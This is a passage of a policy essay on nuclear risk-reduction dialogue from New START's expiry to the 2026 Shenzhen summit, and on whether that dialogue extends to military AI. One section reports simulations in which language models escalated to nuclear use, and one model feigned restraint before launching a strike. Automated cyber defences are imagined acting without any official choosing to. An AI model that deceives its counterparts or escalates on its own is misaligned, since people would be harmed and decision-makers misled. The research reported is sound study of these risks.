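These meetings produced no new agreement. The European Leadership Network commentary says that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, resisted adding risk reduction measures, though both had recently become willing to discuss specific ones. Britain was cautious about widening the agenda or sending higher-ranking representatives because Western governments did not want to resume normal relations with Moscow.

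New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, which also ended the legal basis for inspecting them. Putin had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year but not to continue its verification measures, according to CISAC's *What comes after New START?*, and Washington did not take up the offer. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead, and American officials said they wanted China included. American-Russian and Russian-Chinese agreements on notifying missile launches remain in place, according to NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), but the United States and China have no equivalent.

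The next NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026, also without consensus. It was the third failure in a row, and this time several countries were prepared to obstruct agreement, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The American and Israeli attacks on Iran were a major obstacle. At a discussion afterwards, David Riley, Britain's disarmament ambassador, pointed out that only four review conferences since 1975 have agreed a final document. The minutes, the All-Party Parliamentary Forum on Global Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control's *After the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), also describe risk reduction as one of the strongest areas of agreement in New York. A failed conference is therefore weaker evidence of collapse than it sounds, although the agreement in principle produced no new hotline.

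Contacts increased in the autumn. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* on 24 September that Washington had been talking quietly to China about China's growing arsenal and an American allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. France chaired a meeting of the five powers in New York in the week of 5 October, and they have not published what they discussed. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes how fragile these contacts were. CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied it. On 8 October an American official publicly repeated the testing allegation in a presentation that several diplomats found confrontational.

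On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev line on nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". This is close to what Lovegrove asked for, but it does not include Britain. The leaders set no date, agenda or level for the talks. But according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins arms control.

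Russian officials have since sent mixed signals. The day after the summit, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds to say formal talks would begin, either with Washington or among the three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on the issues raised in Shenzhen, and Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026) listed nuclear risks as a possible subject.

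No state used a nuclear weapon during these years, but dialogue cannot be given much of the credit, because deterrence was operating throughout and nobody can know what would have happened without the phone calls. The record shows that low-level talks can survive a major war, but they did not stop the loss of inspections, which had provided evidence that was hard to fake.

### Strength or dialogue

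Some strategists think that Lovegrove's priorities are out of date. Matthew Kroenig's *Strategic stability in the third nuclear age* (2024) argued that stability will now depend less on dialogue, arms control and risk reduction, and more on a strong American and NATO deterrent. In his view, Russia and China want to overturn the existing order and are prepared to use nuclear threats to do it. Clearing up misunderstandings would not address threats made on purpose. He also argued that effective arms control came only after decades of competition in the Cold War, and may do so again. He wants the United States to prepare to deploy more than the 1,550 strategic warheads that New START allowed.

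The invasion of Ukraine supports the first part of this argument. But Kroenig cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban crisis carried an even chance of nuclear war. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, so strength alone did not make that crisis safe. A larger American force may also look to Beijing like preparation for a first strike, the fear Schelling described.

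Lovegrove and Kroenig differ mainly over where a government should put its effort first. Lovegrove called deterrence indispensable, and Kroenig's recommendations include strategic stability dialogues, hotlines and launch notifications. In May 2026 Kroenig and Alyxandra Marine argued for pursuing three-way arms control even though an early agreement is unlikely. Burns's trip to Ankara fits both approaches, since a deterrent threat has to reach the person it is meant to deter.

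### Talking to a treaty violator

Critics also worry that talks reward governments that break agreements. If Russia can violate a treaty, invade a neighbour and still get talks, it may conclude that violations have few consequences. The Biden administration took this concern seriously enough that in 2022 it wanted some sign of good faith before resuming the dialogue.

Meetings confer status. Before the Shenzhen summit, Ushakov recalled the three countries' alliance in the Second World War, and Xi called them the main victors of that war. For Putin, whom Western governments had tried to isolate, a place at the summit had some value even without an agreement on weapons.

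Withholding a phone call about a stray missile endangers both sides. A sensible policy would separate contacts that prevent accidents from summits and other honours. The United States roughly did this in May 2022, when its defence secretary called Moscow while the formal dialogue stayed suspended. The drawback was that the remaining P5 talks involved officials too junior to agree anything new.

### Why China and Russia hold back

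Lovegrove assumed that every state gains from confidence-building. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explained why Chinese officials have not seen it that way in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025). Wu traced their view to the test ban negotiations, which made arms control look like something strong states impose on others once they have what they need. China's leaders, he wrote, saw the 1963 treaty as an attempt to stop them from getting the bomb. When China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050.

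Secrecy also helps a state with few weapons protect them, because an enemy can't be sure where they are or how many there are. Transparency that reassures Washington may therefore make China's force easier to destroy. Wu thinks Chinese strategists will not treat risk reduction as a shared interest until they are confident that their weapons could survive a first strike. He asked the United States to accept that each country can devastate the other, and to restrain its missile defences and its plans to target Chinese forces. American policy is moving the other way with Golden Dome, a large new missile defence system.

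This explanation is more persuasive about the past than the future. Wu cites estimates that China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and that China is building 320 missile silos, which commercial satellites can see. Kroenig doubts that the motive is to help the arsenal survive an attack, because silos are easy targets. Wu himself wants China to put more weight on reassurance as its forces grow.

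He also gives some evidence that talking helps, if slowly. Since the mid-1980s, unofficial experts have met to inform their governments in track-two dialogues, and in similar meetings that officials also attend. These meetings have trained Chinese specialists, improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine, and let officers of China's missile force observe international nuclear discussions. The Pentagon stopped funding the meetings with officials in 2019 because the formal talks were making no progress. Wu regretted that decision but noted that in-person exchanges have slowly resumed since the pandemic.

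Russia's resistance is more of a bargaining position. NTI reports that Moscow will not make further progress on nuclear risk unless American support for Ukraine changes. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, was puzzled that Russia would give up its ability to monitor American forces just as Washington began to modernise them, and concluded that the Kremlin was seeking any leverage it could find. China made a similar link when it dropped the 2023 talks because of Taiwan. Both cases count against Lovegrove's belief that confidence-building can move ahead whatever the political climate, since a state may withhold a safety measure it values if it thinks the other side wants it more.

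### Dialogue in place of disarmament

Many non-nuclear states share the New Agenda Coalition's worry about risk reduction that isn't linked to disarmament. The Chatham House commentary blamed the 2026 conference's failure partly on the five powers' resistance to seriously discussing disarmament.

A British official could reply that risk reduction is possible now and large cuts are not, and that a nuclear war would end any hope of disarmament. This is a good reason to hold the talks, but it does not show that they lead to disarmament, and so far they have not. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Britain said in June 2025 that it would join NATO's nuclear sharing mission, with aircraft that can carry American bombs. Both countries have since chaired the P5 process, and a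 government that gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT could reasonably ask when the talks will cover reductions.

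## Whether the argument carries over to military AI

Lovegrove did not apply his case for dialogue to the dangers of military AI, but others have. The connection is natural because AI could cause the kind of misreading he wanted dialogue to prevent. But he also relied on states being able to see whether their rivals keep a promise, which is much harder with software than with missiles.

### How AI could cause a miscalculation

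AI could contribute to a nuclear war without having the power to launch a weapon. A state might use it to sort signals from satellites and radars, summarise what an adversary seems to be planning, or defend military networks against hackers. Leaders would still decide whether to fire, but they would depend on the software's output.

They would also have little time, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if launched from a nearby submarine. If a government believes that its rival's AI can find targets and plan strikes faster, it may fear losing its forces before it can act, and so accept weaker evidence of an attack. Schelling's second model covered this problem of oversensitive warning systems. With AI, a rival cannot see the alarm threshold in the program. AI could also help by analysing radar data faster, which would give leaders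 more time to think. The benefit depends largely on whether they use that time to check the alarm or respond sooner.

False data is a separate danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In peacetime, if the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, about 99 per cent of alarms are false. In a crisis, if the chance rises to one in 100, an alarm is about 99 per cent likely to be real. Now suppose a hacker, or a kind of signal missing from the software's training data, raises the false alarm rate to one day in 100. A crisis alarm is then only about 50 per cent likely to be real, but officials who don't know about the fault will still believe the figure is 99 per cent.

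In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Software that merges many sources into one confident assessment might hide the kind of detail that made him doubt the report.

Automated defences could also look like an attack. An American program protecting a satellite ground station might detect an intrusion and disable the computers it came from. If China's early-warning network used the same computers, officers in Beijing would lose some of their ability to detect an incoming attack in the middle of a crisis. Hersman described this danger with shared equipment, but in this case no American official would have chosen to take the risk, and perhaps none would know why Beijing was alarmed. If Chinese defences also responded automatically,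 the two programs could disable several of each other's systems before officials from the two countries spoke.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists similar concerns, including shorter response times, intrusion and misleading outputs. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about technical failures. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said the wording confused general digital risks with those specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. This criticism is fair, because hackers could corrupt warning systems long before anyone put AI in them, and in each of these examples a person still has to believe the error and act on it.

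### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers in each game. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options, adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that model knew it was accidental.

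In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or moved its nuclear forces. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is based on very few games. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so 14 per cent means two games and 7 per cent means one. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars by pushing already extreme choices to the top of the ladder. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

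The games also complicate the idea that understanding a rival makes a crisis safer. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then showed it. Its opponents came to expect this, escalated, and beat it in all four games against other models. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six games out of eight. In one of them it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then chose a broad nuclear campaign on the 19th. Its opponent, Gemini, had judged its past behaviour correctly but still predicted the wrong move. Talks about doctrine have the same weakness, because a government may behave differently once it expects to lose.

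Payne acknowledged that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of other features of the scenarios, because only some scenarios included a deadline. The games also had winners, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the results are more relevant to software that advises officials. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated American-Chinese crisis, and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

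### Promises of human control

Human control of nuclear use is a good test of Lovegrove's principle of regulating behaviour, because all five NPT nuclear powers accept it in some form. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements, which differ in what they cover:

| Statement | Who made it | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
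| Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 | UK | Nuclear weapons, through "human political control" at all times |
| Working paper for the NPT conference, August 2022 | UK, US, France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| Biden-Xi understanding, November 2024 | US, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | China | All relevant weapons systems, with people taking ultimate responsibility |
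| Report to the 2026 NPT conference | Russia | Human judgement to play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |

The word "informing" makes the 2022 working paper broader than the Biden-Xi understanding, which covers only the decision itself. If a president orders a strike because software has wrongly reported an attack, a human being has still made the decision, so the understanding is satisfied. The working paper also covers actions critical to informing the decision, which should include early warning. The Trump administration kept that broader wording in its May 2026 report to the NPT conference.

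Even the broader promise leaves much undefined. Under the Pentagon's definition, a human "in the loop" must select and authorise the target, while a human "on the loop" can only stop an automated action. A general who has four minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is in the loop, but may have no way to check it. The Arms Control Association notes that states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations.

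Other states could detect a broken US promise on anti-satellite tests from the debris in orbit, but they would have no comparable evidence that a state had handed part of its nuclear decision-making to software. Governments have their own reasons to keep people in control, since few leaders want a machine to start a war. But Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. A government worried that its enemies doubt its resolve might find such systems attractive.

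So human control supports Lovegrove's principle only in part. The powers agreed on conduct while failing to agree on arsenals, but conduct was easier to agree on because the wording is vague and nobody can verify compliance.

### The vote on resolution 80/23

Mexico tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard. In its draft, the basis of resolution 80/23, it demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies explaining how they do this, and to tell other states about them where security allows. Mexico's delegate stressed that the draft created no new mechanism and had no budgetary cost, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

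The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, the United States, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea and three other states voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

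Britain had explained its position a month earlier, after the committee vote, in a statement that France delivered for itself, Britain and the United States. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) objected only that the AI text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The three governments also repeated their commitment to human control.

This is a weak reason for opposing a text so close to their own policy. The resolution does mention benefits. The main one is the use Lovegrove had promoted, and the resolution calls for research into AI that could improve the verification of nuclear disarmament. It does not mention benefits for early warning or command, so the three may have wanted more on those uses. They may also have disliked the request to publish how they apply human control, or the emphasis on eliminating nuclear weapons, but they did not say so.

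Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what human control requires in the nuclear field or specify the follow-up work. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to seek agreement and that the nuclear powers had rejected it anyway.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for autumn 2026. Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, reported that Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting the initiative in Madrid on 3 November. Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reported that in early December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also called for human control of nuclear weapons, at a conference that the nuclear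 powers did not attend. States without nuclear weapons are thus pressing hardest for a common rule.

### Why limits on AI are hard to verify

Limits on military AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but an AI model is a file that a state can copy without leaving a trace, hide on an ordinary server, or replace an hour after inspectors leave. The same chips can also run a hospital's software and a targeting program on the same day.

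An inspection thorough enough to be useful may reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that states can agree to limit arms only if monitoring shows enough to catch cheating without exposing the monitored state to attack. Often no such level of monitoring exists. The problem seems likely to be severe for AI. To confirm that a warning system cannot trigger a launch, a foreign inspector might need to see its code, its data and its links to other systems. An inspector who learned which signals confuse the system would also know how to fool it. China is already wary of transparency about its missiles and has little reason to be more open about its software.

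Supporters of AI agreements reply that states can avoid this problem by regulating something other than capabilities. States could adopt a rule on use, for instance that no alert may rest on AI analysis alone. They could share standards for testing military AI without sharing the test results. They could also set up a channel for reporting incidents, which would not require access to each other's systems.

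This is sensible, but less access also means weaker evidence. A bare promise to follow such a rule would be no more informative than Russia's assurance about its exercise. These measures are therefore best suited to problems both sides want to avoid, such as a malfunction, and would do little against a government that sees an advantage in cheating.

Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to keep up. Perry World House has argued that militaries adopt AI slowly enough for agreements to last. Armed forces have to buy a system, test it, connect it to old equipment and train people to use it, so rules don't have to be rewritten with every new model. Nuclear command changes especially slowly. The United States used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its system until 2019. The argument is weaker for intelligence and cyber defence, where new software is easier to install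 and can still shape what a leader believes. The Arms Control Association says militaries are now rapidly integrating AI into all aspects of their operations.

### AI as a tool for verification

AI has sped up some monitoring, as Lovegrove hoped, but it has not reversed the decline of arms control. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri used image-recognition software to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. The software cut the human search time from 60 hours to 42 minutes, with similar accuracy. A government could use the same method to look for new silos or unusual activity at a test site.

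Such software finds things that are visible from above. It cannot show whether a container holds a real warhead, and it does not replace the access that ended with New START. More than three years after Lovegrove's speech, Resolution 80/23 described AI's contribution to disarmament verification as a "potential" opportunity. Cost is also an obstacle. When Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of scientific experts on verification in 2025, the United States voted against it for that reason.

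### Current proposals

In September 2026, American and Chinese experts in track-two dialogue proposed ideas including red lines for military AI, a hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of human control. The definition looks the most useful, because two governments can now make the same promise and mean different things by it. It might also help with Russia, which objected in 2024 to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

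An incident hotline would let a government say quickly that a drone or a cyber defence program had acted by mistake. The opponent sees the action but not the intention, a difficulty reflected in Payne's accident rule. It would therefore need some reason to believe the message, such as a visible order to pull forces back. The hotline would also work only if the other side answered, and China's defence minister declined to take a call after the balloon incident.

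Others have proposed a P5 working group on AI. The five governments increasingly recognise the implications of AI in nuclear command, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024). But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote that P5 talks did not cover the subject. The News International reported that in May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide on nuclear use, and said such a statement would be welcome in a P5 context. The group that wrote the P5 glossary is a precedent for a working group, but it worked slowly.

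A larger group of states meets at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries endorsed the text of the September 2024 summit in Seoul, which called for human control of nuclear decisions. They included the United States, Britain and France, but not China. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. Britain and France did so again, but the United States and China did not.

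### Why Washington and Beijing are cautious

The Trump administration objects to international rules on AI more than to human control. In late 2025 it also opposed a much milder UN resolution that arranged informal exchanges on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation feared a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology", and links this to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition weakened the outcome of UN talks on autonomous weapons a year later. The outcome left open whether any future measures would be binding.

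China has other reasons. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its access to the technology. From Beijing's point of view, the United States was asking for cooperation on safety while trying to keep China behind. Wu's account of Chinese attitudes to nuclear arms control suggests that Chinese officials may also suspect the stronger power of writing rules to protect its lead.

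The Biden-Xi understanding came six months after the Geneva meeting, so these suspicions did not prevent a brief joint statement. But in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce human control. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Putin and Xi promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to begin such discussions.
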